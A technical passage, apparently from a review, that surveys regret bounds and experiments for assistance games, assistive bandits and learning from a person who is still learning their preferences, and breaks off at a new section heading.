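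The person's algorithm must keep changes to the plan rare. An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its fractions after every round, so each new draw could produce a different policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead use one that changes its fractions only occasionally. They also reuse the same random numbers in every draw, so unchanged fractions always give the same policy. The number of changes is then at most about √(M_A M_H T). In a game of a million rounds where each side has ten actions, that is one change per hundred rounds.

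This stability makes the plans themselves somewhat worse. In the same game, the bound on central regret rises from about 15√T to 100√T.

Substituting the number of changes into the tracking term gives

M_H √(M_A T × √(M_A M_H T)) = M_H^(5/4) × M_A^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

Central regret is of order M_A M_H √T, which matters less as T grows. The overall rate is therefore T^(3/4).

The same formulas allow a better exponent. The person's algorithm accepts any limit S on the number of changes. If S is below √T, central regret grows roughly as T/S, while tracking regret grows as √(TS). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues choose S close to √T, which keeps central regret at √T but leaves tracking regret at T^(3/4). With S close to T^(1/3), both would grow as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the game with ten actions each, this bound would become informative after about 8 million rounds, compared with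 100 million for the published one.

### Agreeing on a code beforehand

The assistant loses most of its reward while working out what has changed. If the players can agree on a code before the game, the person can announce each new policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have them agree on a random string of the person's actions that means "the plan has changed" and a table that translates other strings of actions into assistant policies. When the plan changes, the person plays the random string and then the string for the assistant's new policy, and the assistant switches to it at once.

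If each player has ten actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the warning string is 12 actions long and the policy takes another 10. The chance that the person's ordinary actions match the warning string by accident at any point in the game is at most one in a million. That calculation requires the players to draw the string at random, independently of the person's preferences and plans.

During those 22 rounds the person's actions have nothing to do with what they want at the time, so the pair may earn nothing. If the plan changes 10,000 times in a million rounds, announcements take up 22 percent of the game. But the cost per change grows only with the logarithm of T, so the total grows roughly as √T. Adding central regret gives a bound of order

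M_A M_H √T + M_H √(M_H M_A T),

ignoring logarithms.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe √T as the optimal rate and prove that no pair of algorithms can avoid regret of that order. Their proof uses a game in which the person has only one action and the assistant guesses the tosses of a coin so slightly biased that T tosses are too few to tell reliably which side is more likely. However, the proof applies to exact regret, which is measured against the best possible score, while the main theorems use 63 percent of that score as their benchmark. In this game, the reduced benchmark is only about a third of the points, and random guessing earns half. Any guesser therefore beats it, so the proof does not show that √T is the best possible rate for the reduced benchmark.

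### How many rounds the bounds need

A regret bound is uninformative while it exceeds T, because the players cannot lose more than one point per round. If each player has ten actions, the main term of the first bound is 100 × T^(3/4), which exceeds T for the first 100 million rounds. The bound with a code has two terms of 100√T each, and their sum exceeds T for the first 40,000 rounds. The table uses all the terms of both bounds but ignores logarithms and hidden constants.

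| Actions (person, assistant) | Bound | Says something after | Average regret below 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | No prior agreement | 1,600 rounds | 9.4 million rounds |
| 2, 3 | Shared code | 120 rounds | 12,000 rounds |
| 10, 10 | No prior agreement | 100 million rounds | 1 trillion rounds |
| 10, 10 | Shared code | 40,000 rounds | 4 million rounds |

The first bound is so weak at the start because the plan changes faster than the assistant can learn to respond to it. In a game of a million rounds, each plan lasts about 100 rounds. An assistant with ten possible responses to each of ten actions has 100 combinations to test, so it could try each one only about once before the plan changes.

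The logarithms greatly increase the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret. When the human and the assistant have ten actions each, the logarithmic factor in the first bound is about 20 at 100 million rounds. Average regret falls only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cancelling this factor would take at least 160,000 times as many rounds.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real pair might learn much sooner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no simulations, so there is no measurement of how far typical performance is from the bounds.

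### Preferences that respond to past play

Both rates depend on the players having no influence on later preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop this assumption in a game with three preferences and two signals. The players earn a point only if the assistant names the right preference. An adversary chooses each preference after seeing the players' past behavior. The adversary knows the probabilities in their current policies but not the actions they are about to draw.

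The assistant can identify a preference more than half the time only if at least one signal leads it to name that preference with probability above one half. Each signal can do this for only one preference, so two signals can do it for at most two. The assistant identifies the third at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one in every round. The players therefore earn at most T/2 on average.

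The rarest of the three preferences comes up in at most a third of the T rounds, so a fixed convention for the other two, chosen in hindsight, would have earned the human and assistant at least 2T/3 points. This exceeds what they actually earned by at least T/6, so their regret is at least 100 points in 600 rounds. Learning for longer does not bring the average regret below 1/6 of a point per round.

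The argument works because the players draw their actions separately. If they could toss a shared coin that the adversary couldn't see, they could choose together which two preferences to serve in each round, and every preference would be served two thirds of the time.

This bound also concerns exact regret. The example does not rule out the weaker guarantee, because the reduced benchmark is only 63 percent of two thirds, or 0.42 points per round, and the adversary cannot be sure of holding the players below 0.5. A larger version with five preferences and four signals does rule it out. The reduced benchmark is then at least 0.506 points per round and the players still earn at most 0.5, so they lose at least 0.006 points per round. With many more preferences and signals, that loss approaches 0.13.

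A person who rarely changes their plan is also easy to exploit. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) proves this for a single learner with two options, where an adversary adds one point of loss whenever the learner repeats its last choice. A learner that switches at most S times in T rounds has regret of at least (T − 1)/2 − S. With 1,001 rounds and 100 switches, the regret is at least 400 points.

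No real person's preferences are this adversarial, but some depend on what came before. Someone may be tired of the playlist they heard yesterday, or may have acquired a taste for it, as Bob did for conspiracy theories. The upper bounds no longer apply in these cases, but the lower bounds do not show that learning fails, and predictable boredom might even be easy to learn.

### Whether people would play their part

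Nobody could run the person's algorithm in their head. If the person and the assistant each have ten actions, the person would have to remember every past preference and sample from a distribution over 100 fractions. Software could do the calculation, but the person would have to enter their preference after every round. The software could then send those preferences straight to the assistant, which would make most of the game unnecessary.

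People might still behave in a roughly similar way, with one player keeping a convention steady while the other adapts. In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) asked 152 people to develop codes for geometric figures in pairs, using a few letters. After each round, both players saw the figure and the receiver's message for it, and could change their own codes. Of the 57 pairs with more letters to choose from, 28 shared a code at the end of the first 60 rounds.

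Pairs agreed more when one player made most of the changes. If both players adopt the other's code after a mismatch, they swap codes and still disagree, but if only one changes, each change brings the codes closer. Selten and Warglien observed who made the changes without assigning anyone to lead, so the result is a correlation, though it fits the division of labour in the algorithms.

Signalling games are a closer match to the model, because one player sees a state and sends a signal, and the other acts on it. In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2021) ran 16 sessions, each with six senders and six receivers who changed partners at random every round. With two states and two signals, seven of eight sessions came close to a perfect convention within 60 rounds. With three states and two signals, where the best possible success rate is two thirds, only three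 of twelve sessions came close to that rate. Four of the twelve ran for 90 rounds, but the extra time did not help. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, in *David Lewis in the Lab*, also found that small groups can settle quickly on what signals mean, though Cochran and Barrett describe that paper's results with three states and three signals as mixed.

The game with three states and two signals is the same size as the smaller game in the table. Without a prior agreement, the theory gives no useful bound for this game until long after the point at which these sessions ended. In the simplest game, people learned faster than the general bound guarantees.

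Cochran and Barrett think most people keep a signal or response that works and drop it after it has failed a few times in a row. In the simplest game, about 90 percent of players repeated their first successful choice at the next opportunity, whereas gradual reinforcement learning predicts 67 percent. Senders were slightly slower to change than receivers. Three senders, but no receivers, kept the same choices throughout. One of those senders explained in a survey that they planned to let the receivers learn their signals.

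This suggests that people have some of the stability the theory requires. But unlike the person in the theorem, they change their signals when the other player fails to understand. The difference matters when there are fewer signals than states. With three states and two signals, some messages fail even under the best convention, so a sender who reacts to repeated failure will abandon that convention, which the prescribed algorithm would keep.

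The experiments also made learning easier in one respect, because receivers saw the true state after every round. The assistant in the model sees only a reward, so after a failed response it still has to work out which of the others would have been right.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can achieve √T regret without agreeing on a code, and whether the bounds must grow so quickly with the number of actions. They also suggest extending the results to long interactions under a single preference and to assistants with private information. The first extension would bring the theory closer to the original assistance game, in which θ stays fixed and every action can change the situation both players face next.

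## A person who is still learning what they want

In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person sees their own preference before acting in each round, but people often don't know what they prefer. Someone who has never eaten durian can't tell by thinking about it whether they will like it, and may need several tries to be sure. Until then, an assistant that learns from their choices is learning from their guesses about what they like.

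Chan and colleagues model this situation as an assistive bandit. It has several arms with fixed average rewards that neither player knows at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards they have seen so far.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what reward it gave. The assistant never sees the reward.

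A robot might help someone organise their desk. If the owner asks for the lamp on the left, the robot may put it on the right instead, and only the owner finds out how well the new layout works. The robot therefore controls what the owner experiences, and so what they learn. It can try layouts the owner would never have asked for.

Regret in this game depends only on the arms that the assistant pulls. A bad suggestion costs nothing if the assistant overrides it.

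### What the person's ignorance costs

As described earlier, total expected regret stays finite if the person knows which arm is best, despite occasional slips, and the assistant copies their most frequent suggestion. If the person suggests the best arm with frequency f* and arm *i* with frequency f_i, Chan and colleagues prove that this total is at most

Σ (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)², summed over the inferior arms.

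The proof shows that after *t* rounds, the chance that an inferior arm has at least as many suggestions as the best one is at most exp(−t(√f* − √f_i)²). The sum of this bound over all rounds is finite.

With two arms, if the person suggests the best one 60 percent of the time, the bound is about 49.5 times the gap between the arms' average rewards. A person who pulled the arms themselves at the same frequencies would lose that much in 124 rounds and then keep losing. If the person suggests the best arm 90 percent of the time, the bound falls to 2.5 times the gap. The actual loss is lower than these bounds. In the 60–40 case, an exact calculation gives 12 times the gap if the assistant breaks ties at random.

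No such ceiling exists when the person is still learning. Even a player who sees every reward has at least logarithmic regret, because they must keep going back to arms that look worse in case the early rewards were unlucky. The assistant learns about rewards only through the person, so the pair can't do better than that player. Suppose two arms pay one point 80 and 40 percent of the time. By the standard formula, any strategy that works well whatever the arms pay has long-run regret of at least about 1.05 × ln T, where T is the number of rounds. This lower bound rises by about 2.4 points each time T grows tenfold.

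An assistant can always match the person's results by following every suggestion the person makes, so it is useful only if it can do better than someone who learns badly.

### Exploring on the person's behalf

Chan and colleagues show that an assistant can achieve consistency with any "noisily greedy" person, meaning someone who suggests the arm with the highest average reward to date more often than any other arm. Left alone, such a person may give up on a good arm after a few bad results. To prevent this, the assistant sets aside some rounds, less and less often, to pull each arm in turn regardless of what the person suggests. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often.

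For example, it could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. With four arms, it would have explored each arm 25 times after 10,000 rounds, using 1 percent of the rounds. After a million rounds, it would have explored each arm 250 times, using 0.1 percent.

The proof uses the fact that exploration never stops under this schedule, so the average reward the person has seen from each arm converges to the true mean. From some point on, the best arm has the highest average and the person suggests it most often. Its total number of suggestions eventually overtakes the others, and the assistant then pulls it in every round not set aside for exploring. The share of exploring rounds goes to zero, so the average regret does too.

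In this scheme, the assistant never estimates a reward. It only has to make sure the person sees enough of every arm to rank them correctly.

A consistent pair can still learn slowly. In the example, exploration alone causes regret of order √T. Old suggestions also keep their full weight, so if the person favoured the wrong one of two arms for the first 1,000 rounds, it takes roughly another 1,000 rounds for later suggestions to outnumber the early ones.

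### Mistaking a learner for an expert

If the assistant copies the most frequent suggestion without exploring, both players can get stuck on the wrong arm forever. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner with two arms, one of which has a known value.

Suppose a person's usual café is always worth 0.5 points. A new café serves a good meal, worth 1, on 70 percent of visits and a bad one, worth 0, on the rest. The person tries the new café first. If the meal is bad, which has a 30 percent chance, their average for that café is 0, and they suggest the usual one. Each café now has one suggestion. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it chooses the usual café, where the person learns nothing about the new one. The person therefore keeps suggesting the usual café, and the pair never returns to the new one. They lose 0.2 points per round in 30 percent of games,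 so the expected regret per round never falls below 0.06.

A greedy person would get stuck in the same way without the assistant. Copying does more harm when the person has a habit that would have got them unstuck. Suppose they suggest a café at random in 10 percent of rounds. Alone, they would return to the new café about once in 20 rounds, discover that it is better, and lose only 0.01 points per round in the long run. The assistant treats these suggestions as slips and overrules them, so after a bad first meal there is about an 85 percent chance that the pair never visits the new café again. Their expected loss is therefore at least 0.05 points per round, compared with 0.01 for the person alone.

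An expert's mistakes are independent of each other, so they average out, but a learner's mistaken belief affects which rewards they see next, so the mistake can persist. Seven years later, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan called this the paper's main result because it shows that an assistant may stop a person from finding out what they like.

### A poor strategy that is easy to assist

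Win-stay-lose-shift is a simple rule for playing a bandit in which a person repeats the last arm if it gave a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) traces it to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who proposed it as an early bandit algorithm. Someone who follows it never settles on an arm. If one arm gives a point 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, they spend a quarter of their rounds on the worse arm and average 0.1 points per round less than if they always played the better one.

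The same person can be part of an optimal team if the assistant knows the rule. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the assistant has just pulled arm 3. If the person suggests arm 3 again, the reward was 1; otherwise it was 0. The assistant receives this suggestion before its next pull, so it knows every past reward and can run the best available bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself. In the same example, regret over 10,000 rounds could fall from 1,000 points to on the order of 10.

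A person could achieve the same by suggesting arm 1 after every reward of 1 and arm 2 after every reward of 0, though this would be a senseless way to choose. Both codes work only if the assistant is free to ignore a suggestion after learning from it. They also require that there be only two possible rewards, since "stay" or "shift" could not convey a score out of ten.

*Human irrationality* found a similar effect outside bandits, in a driving simulation. A far-sighted driver made the same manoeuvre whether or not they cared about speed. A short-sighted driver began to overtake if they liked speed and stayed in lane if they didn't. An assistant that knew the driver was short-sighted could therefore learn whether they liked speed, which it could not have learned from ideal driving.

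Real people follow win-stay-lose-shift only loosely. *Citizen Social Lab* (2018) reports three experiments in which participants guessed whether a market would rise or fall. They repeated their choice after 68 to 72 percent of wins and changed it after 52 to 60 percent of losses. If wins and losses are equally common, someone who stays after 70 percent of wins and shifts after 57 percent of losses conveys only about 0.05 bits about each result, compared with one bit for someone who follows the rule perfectly. An assistant would need nearly 20 rounds with the typical participant to learn as much as it learns in one round with a perfect follower, so it cannot achieve the theorem's optimal regret with such a person.

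### How much the person has to convey

Chan and colleagues generalise this point with a bound on information. If each of *N* arms is equally likely to be the best, and the assistant pulls an inferior arm with probability at most *f*, then the person's suggestions so far must contain at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

about which arm is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10 percent, this is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits.

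The bound comes from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. Chan and colleagues subtract a generous 1 bit to allow for uncertainty about whether the assistant is right. At an error rate of 10 percent, that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, and the full inequality requires 1.37 bits. The difference matters most with few arms. With two arms, the simple formula gives −0.1 bits, which is no constraint, while the full inequality requires 0.53 bits.

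A person who knew the best of four arms could convey the two bits that identify it in a single suggestion, but a person who is still learning must first find out which arm is best. Chan and colleagues show that this person's suggestions must carry at least the same minimum amount of information about the arms and rewards the person has observed. The assistant therefore has to give the person enough experience of the arms as well as interpret their suggestions. For regret to grow only logarithmically, the assistant's chance of a mistake in round *t* must fall in proportion to 1/*t*. An assistant that always pulls the arm it currently thinks best cannot achieve this, because the person sees too little of the other arms.

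### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these results in simulated games of 50 rounds with four arms. Each arm paid 0 or 1, and the program drew its chance of paying uniformly between 0 and 1. The simulated people used five learning strategies:

- ε-greedy, which suggests the arm with the best average so far but picks at random in 10 percent of rounds;
- win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS);
- Thompson sampling, which suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far;
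- upper credible limit (UCL), a model of how people play bandits, which favours arms that have paid well or that the person is still unsure about, with some random noise;
- the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

A sixth simulated person, the noisy expert, knew the best arm and made random errors.

Working out how the ideal assistant would behave is difficult because it must estimate what the person believes. After 50 pulls spread evenly over four arms, the person could have seen any of about 33,000 combinations of success counts. Chan and colleagues instead trained a separate neural network for each type of person, with a memory of past suggestions and pulls. The training program used the simulated rewards to improve the network, but the network received only suggestions and pulls as input. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research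 paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls running a conventional solver for hours to confirm that the networks had found optimal policies in some of the environments.

With the correct model of the person, the assistant improved the results of all four suboptimal learners. WSLS gained the most, with average regret falling from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index alone, the best unassisted strategy. In theory the assistant could have closed the remaining gap, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. This also explains why the Gittins player did slightly worse with help.

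They also measured how much the first five suggestions revealed about the best arm. Across 12 strategies, including less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, the correlation between the amount revealed and the assisted regret was −0.82, and more predictable strategies were easier to assist. This is consistent with the information bound, but 12 programs from a few families are not a representative sample of how humans learn.

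In a separate test, an observer inferred the arms' payoffs from five of a person's choices. When it correctly modeled the person as following WSLS, the probability density it assigned to the true payoffs rose to about 2.6 times its starting value. When it modeled learners as noisy experts, that density fell below its starting value for ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCL, so the observer would have done better to ignore those learners' choices.

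To measure the effect of such errors, Chan and colleagues paired every trained assistant with every type of person. The table shows, to one decimal place, how many more or fewer points each pair scored over 50 rounds than the person scored alone.

| Actual person | Assistant assumes ε-greedy | WSLS | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
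| WSLS | +0.9 | +3.8 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Thompson | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | +1.8 | −1.2 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Gittins | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Noisy expert | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | −3.1 | +1.5 |

In 16 of the 30 mismatched pairings, the person would have been better off alone. An assistant that mistook a learner for a noisy expert harmed every type of learner except UCL, and the ε-greedy person lost about four points. Only an assistant with exactly the right model could help that person.

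Assuming the wrong kind of learning was often less harmful than assuming none. An assistant that expected an ε-greedy person helped all four suboptimal learners, so it is the safest choice in this table for a designer who doesn't know how users learn. An assistant that expected the Gittins index harmed every learner but UCL, which shows that modelling the person as a learner can still do harm if the model overestimates how well they learn.

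Chan and colleagues also tested a variant in which the assistant decides at the start of each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. It sees what the person would choose only if it gives up its turn. The trained assistant typically went through three phases. It first explored, pulling the arms evenly so that the person could learn what each was worth. Then it let the person choose for a while and observed. Finally, it exploited what it had learned by pulling the arm it believed was best for the remaining rounds. An assistant trained with a noisy expert skipped the exploring phase because the expert had nothing to learn.

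WSLS is less attractive in this variant because every choice the person makes takes effect, so switching to a random arm conveys information but also loses reward. Assistance still reduced regret for WSLS, ε-greedy and UCL.

### Later extensions, and what people have shown

Chan and colleagues used simple strategies in place of human participants, which they list as a major limitation. In a later review of the paper, Chan wrote that it would have been much stronger with even a toy application to real human data. Chan also thinks that almost nobody in AI safety has built on the paper, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models.

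*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) directly extends this work by adding a person who weighs losses more heavily than gains and misjudges probabilities. The assistant sees what kind of reward each pull brings but not how much the person values it, and it knows the exact form of their bias. Over 300 simulated games in which the risky arm was better, the pair earned 84.12 points on average and the person alone earned 81.98, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). An unbiased player earned 100.44. When the safe arm was better, the bias helped, and correcting it reduced the score from 161.41 to 159.18.

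Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study an observer who watches a learner but doesn't choose any arms. They prove that if the learner pulls an inferior arm *n* times on average, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) in estimating that arm's reward. An efficient learner pulls inferior arms only about ln T times in T rounds, so people who are better at finding what they like reveal less about the other options. Halving the error limit for such a learner requires quadrupling ln T, for example by going from 1,000 rounds to a trillion.

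How a person explores also affects what an observer can infer. Some learners drop an arm as soon as its average falls clearly behind, so an observer who knows this rule can estimate the gap between the arms from how long the learner took. If a learner instead tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one, the time taken doesn't help the observer estimate the gap.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that low regret alone isn't enough for an observer to learn a person's rewards. Someone who always chooses the same arm has no regret if the other arms are worthless or if all the arms are equally good, so their choices can't distinguish these cases. The observer can still find good arms by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's regret is then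 at most one point higher than the person's. The observer can learn the full rewards if the person still picks inferior arms, with a frequency that depends on how good those arms seem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the person, as the assistant does in the assistive bandit.

A newer method, from *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026), recovers what the learner currently believes, which may differ from the truth. It infers these beliefs from how often the learner chooses each arm. Suppose there are two arms, the learner is equally unsure about both (a standard deviation of 0.2), and their choices follow a normal curve. If they choose one arm 69 percent of the time, they believe it is better by about 0.2. If they choose it 99.9 percent of the time, the believed gap is 1.24, and at 99.99 percent it is 1.49. An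 observer could rarely distinguish these last two cases from a record of choices, so the method works only while the learner is still exploring.

It also needs good estimates of the choice frequencies, which can come from watching a learner who makes many choices between updates. With four arms and 20 blocks of 1,000 choices each, Petriconi and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. They tested the method on simulated learners, and few people would make 1,000 choices before changing their minds.

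An assistant that controls what the person tries can avoid some of these limits if it chooses the experiences well. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper, argues that more experience does not necessarily teach people more about their tastes. Whether people discover their preferences or keep a mistaken belief depends on their pattern of consumption, so a provider that decides which goods they encounter together can also control how fast they learn.

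In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) provide the most direct evidence from people. They asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater and to state a preference on ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature. Examples led to a stated preference in 85 percent of cases, and explanations did so in 75 percent. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happy with the sweater.

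Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who initially know only a few of their own preferences. A shopper forms others only when the model asks about, illustrates or explains the right feature. At the end, the shopper picks one of five recommended items. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received every preference at the start, it found the right item 94.3 percent of the time. After five turns of conversation with a shopper who was still forming preferences, the model and shopper together arrived at the right item only 27.6 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 56 percent in any of the three product areas. Some models relied heavily on questions (GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine), but a question doesn't help a shopper who needs to see examples before forming an opinion.

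## How the quality of the person's feedback sets the rate

How fast an assistant learns from a person's choices depends on how much each choice reveals, which can change as the two interact. If the person is still learning what they like, their choices reveal more as they gain experience. Good advice from the assistant can make choices reveal less, because people choose for themselves while the advice is poor but may follow it without using what they know once it improves. Researchers have calculated how fast an assistant can learn in both situations, and in each it learns much faster if it changes what it shows or tells the person.

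### A person who knows their objective

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* analyses a service that offers a person two items in each round and observes only which one they pick. Each item is a list of *d* numbers, such as a film's length, pace and amount of violence. Its value to the person is the sum of these numbers weighted by θ. Rescaling θ never changes a choice, so θ is fixed at length 1 and the assistant only has to learn its direction. Regret measures how much less the two items are worth in total than the best item offered twice.

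If the person knows θ exactly, the assistant can offer two items, with features *g* and −*g*, and the person's choice shows which is closer to the direction of θ. Each choice cuts an ellipsoid of possible objectives, as in the method of Amin and colleagues, but here the assistant also chooses where to cut.

The assistant needs to cut across the ellipsoid's longest axis, because reducing the volume alone could leave a very thin disc, which has almost no volume but still contains directions that are far apart. It should also cut through the centre, to remove half the volume. But every cut passes through the origin, so a cut straight across the longest axis usually misses the centre. The algorithm therefore uses the two longest axes together, because some direction in the plane they span always gives a cut through the centre. Over many rounds, the ellipsoid becomes a needle that points along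 θ.

After *T* comparisons, the error in θ is at most

2√(d − 1) × exp(2/d − T/(2d²)).

With ten features, the error falls below 0.01 after 1,320 comparisons, and each further halving takes 139 more. At one bit per answer, the theoretical minimum for an error of 0.01 is only about 63 comparisons. But the error still falls exponentially, as in the binary search of Amin and colleagues.

### A person whose answers improve with experience

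The main model drops the assumption that the person knows θ. Instead, the person estimates it from the items they have tried and uses the current estimate to choose between the two items on offer. They then observe the chosen item's value with some random noise and update the estimate. The assistant sees which item the person chose but not the value they observed.

The model doesn't specify how the person learns. It only assumes that they judge an item accurately if they have tried similar ones. With high probability, and up to a constant, their error in judging an item in round *t* is at most

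c × t^γ × (unfamiliarity of the item).

An item's unfamiliarity is about 1/√n if the person has tried *n* items of exactly the same kind. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1/2, sets how slowly the person's estimate converges. The person may also favour unfamiliar items out of curiosity, or avoid them out of caution, by up to c × t^γ times the unfamiliarity. They may switch between the two from round to round. A person who meets both conditions is, in the paper's terms, (c, γ)-rational.

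If a person's experience is spread evenly over all kinds of items, their error falls as t^(γ − 1/2). Someone who fits a linear regression to their own experiences has a γ of almost zero. At γ = 1/2, the error may not fall at all, and no assistant can guarantee sublinear regret.

Like the café-goer in the assistive bandit, this person can get stuck. If the assistant neglects some kind of item early on, the person may keep rejecting the best item whenever it appears.

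The algorithm for this person, Noise-Robust Active Ellipsoid Search, adds a check before each cut:

1. Find the most useful comparison, as if the person knew θ.
2. Calculate the largest error the person could make on it, given what they have tried.
3. If this error is at most 1/(kd) of the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction, where *k* is a constant above 1, make the comparison and cut. Move the cut back by the size of the possible error, so that θ stays inside.
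4. Otherwise, offer two items that both contain some of what the person knows least. They gain experience whichever one they choose, and the assistant ignores the choice.
5. After T₀ rounds, stop asking questions and recommend the item that is best under the current estimate.

(The paper's prose reverses the inequality in step 3, but its pseudocode and proof use the version given here.) The limit depends on *d* because, if a cut moves back by 1/*d* of the half-width or more, the smallest ellipsoid around what remains is no smaller than the old one.

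Step 3 becomes harder to pass as the ellipsoid narrows. Each time its width halves, the person's answers must be twice as accurate, which takes four times as much experience if γ is 0 and 16 times as much if γ is 0.25. So the assistant can't make the exponential progress possible with an informed person, because the person's learning limits how fast it can learn.

### The rate and the gap below it

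With a suitable T₀, regret is at most of order d² × T^(1/2 + γ), ignoring logarithms. The table shows how strongly this bound depends on γ. Its last column assumes ten features and ignores constants as well as logarithms.

| γ | Extra experience needed for answers ten times as accurate | Growth of regret | Bound falls below one point per round after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | T^0.5 | 10,000 rounds |
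| 0.1 | 316 times | T^0.6 | 100,000 rounds |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | T^0.75 | 100 million rounds |
| 0.4 | 10 billion times | T^0.9 | 10²⁰ rounds |

The theorem requires a dense set of items with a rounded boundary, like that of a ball. On such a set, an error of ε in the estimate adds only about ε² to the loss each round. The assistant must also know upper limits for *c* and γ. If it assumes too small a γ, it will trust the person's answers too early, and one bad cut can permanently remove the true objective.

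The same formulas allow a smaller exponent than the published one when γ is above zero. If we ignore *d*, the squared error after T₀ rounds is of order T₀^(2γ − 1), so the first phase adds about T₀ to the regret and the remaining rounds add about T × T₀^(2γ − 1). The two amounts are equal when T₀ is T^(1/(2 − 2γ)), and regret then grows at that rate. For γ = 0.25, the rate is T^(2/3) instead of the published T^(3/4).

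The paper also proves a lower bound. For large enough *T*, every algorithm has regret of at least 0.034 × (d − 1) × √T with some objective. As in the assistive bandit, the assistant can't do better than the best player who sees the values directly. The upper and lower bounds grow at nearly the same rate in *T* when γ is close to zero. For larger γ, the paper does not determine the best possible rate. Standard proofs of lower bounds rely on random noise, but this person's errors can follow any pattern within the limit.

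In simulations with five features, the algorithm had lower regret than three established methods for learning from comparisons. Two of them failed because they treat errors as random. The third did adequately when the simulated person started with broad experience, but much worse when the person knew only some kinds of item. With 10 or 20 features, the new algorithm's advantage appeared only in longer games. Regret also rose with γ, as the theory predicts, but that test used only games of 10,000 rounds, so it couldn't confirm the exponent. All the results are averages of ten runs on one problem, with a program simulating the person.

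### Errors that fade whatever the assistant does

People also gain experience outside the assistant's control. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) assume that the person's errors shrink over time, whatever the assistant shows them. The person's chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in value plus an error. In round *t*, this error can take any value up to C × t^(ρ − 1), where C is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ equals 1/2 + γ, errors shrink at the same rate as those of a (c, γ)-rational person with evenly spread experience.

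The value of an option can be any smooth function that falls away from its peak at least as fast as a parabola. The algorithm compares its current option with a random one nearby and adjusts towards whichever the person prefers. It takes smaller steps when ρ is larger, so that wrong answers do less damage. Cheng and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

d × max(√T, T^ρ),

apart from logarithms, and that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. Errors that shrink at least as fast as 1/√t therefore don't affect the rate. If they shrink more slowly, regret grows in proportion to the total error.

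Studies in which the person's errors need not shrink have found lower bounds of the same order for the same total error, in somewhat different settings. An assistant may therefore gain little from knowing that the person is improving. The proof uses a constant error small enough to be allowed in every round, so it does not rely on the larger errors allowed early on. Suppose *T* is 10,000, ρ is 0.75 and C is 1, so the largest allowed error falls from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in the last. A constant error of 0.1 stays within the limit throughout and can completely hide a preference of that strength.

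Cheng and colleagues also prove this lower bound for values that are linear in the features, and say it settles the question left open by *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. That seems too strong. Their proof gives the person weights of size T^(ρ − 1), which shrink as the game gets longer. In the earlier model θ has length 1, so at least one weight is 1/√d or more, which is large enough to detect once the errors have faded. The proof also lets the options fill a cube, which lacks the rounded boundary that the earlier theorem requires. The best rate for a fixed γ above zero therefore still appears to be open, and the T^(2/3) calculation suggests that the published upper bound can be improved.

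The assistant also has to know ρ in advance, which is unlikely with a real person. If it doesn't, it has to choose between speed and caution. When tuned for speed, the algorithm has regret of about √T with a person who makes no errors, but if ρ turns out to be 0.6, its regret is only guaranteed to grow no faster than T^0.85. More cautious tuning improves that guarantee to T^0.75, but regret can then grow as T^0.75 even if the person makes no errors.

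### Advice that people follow blindly

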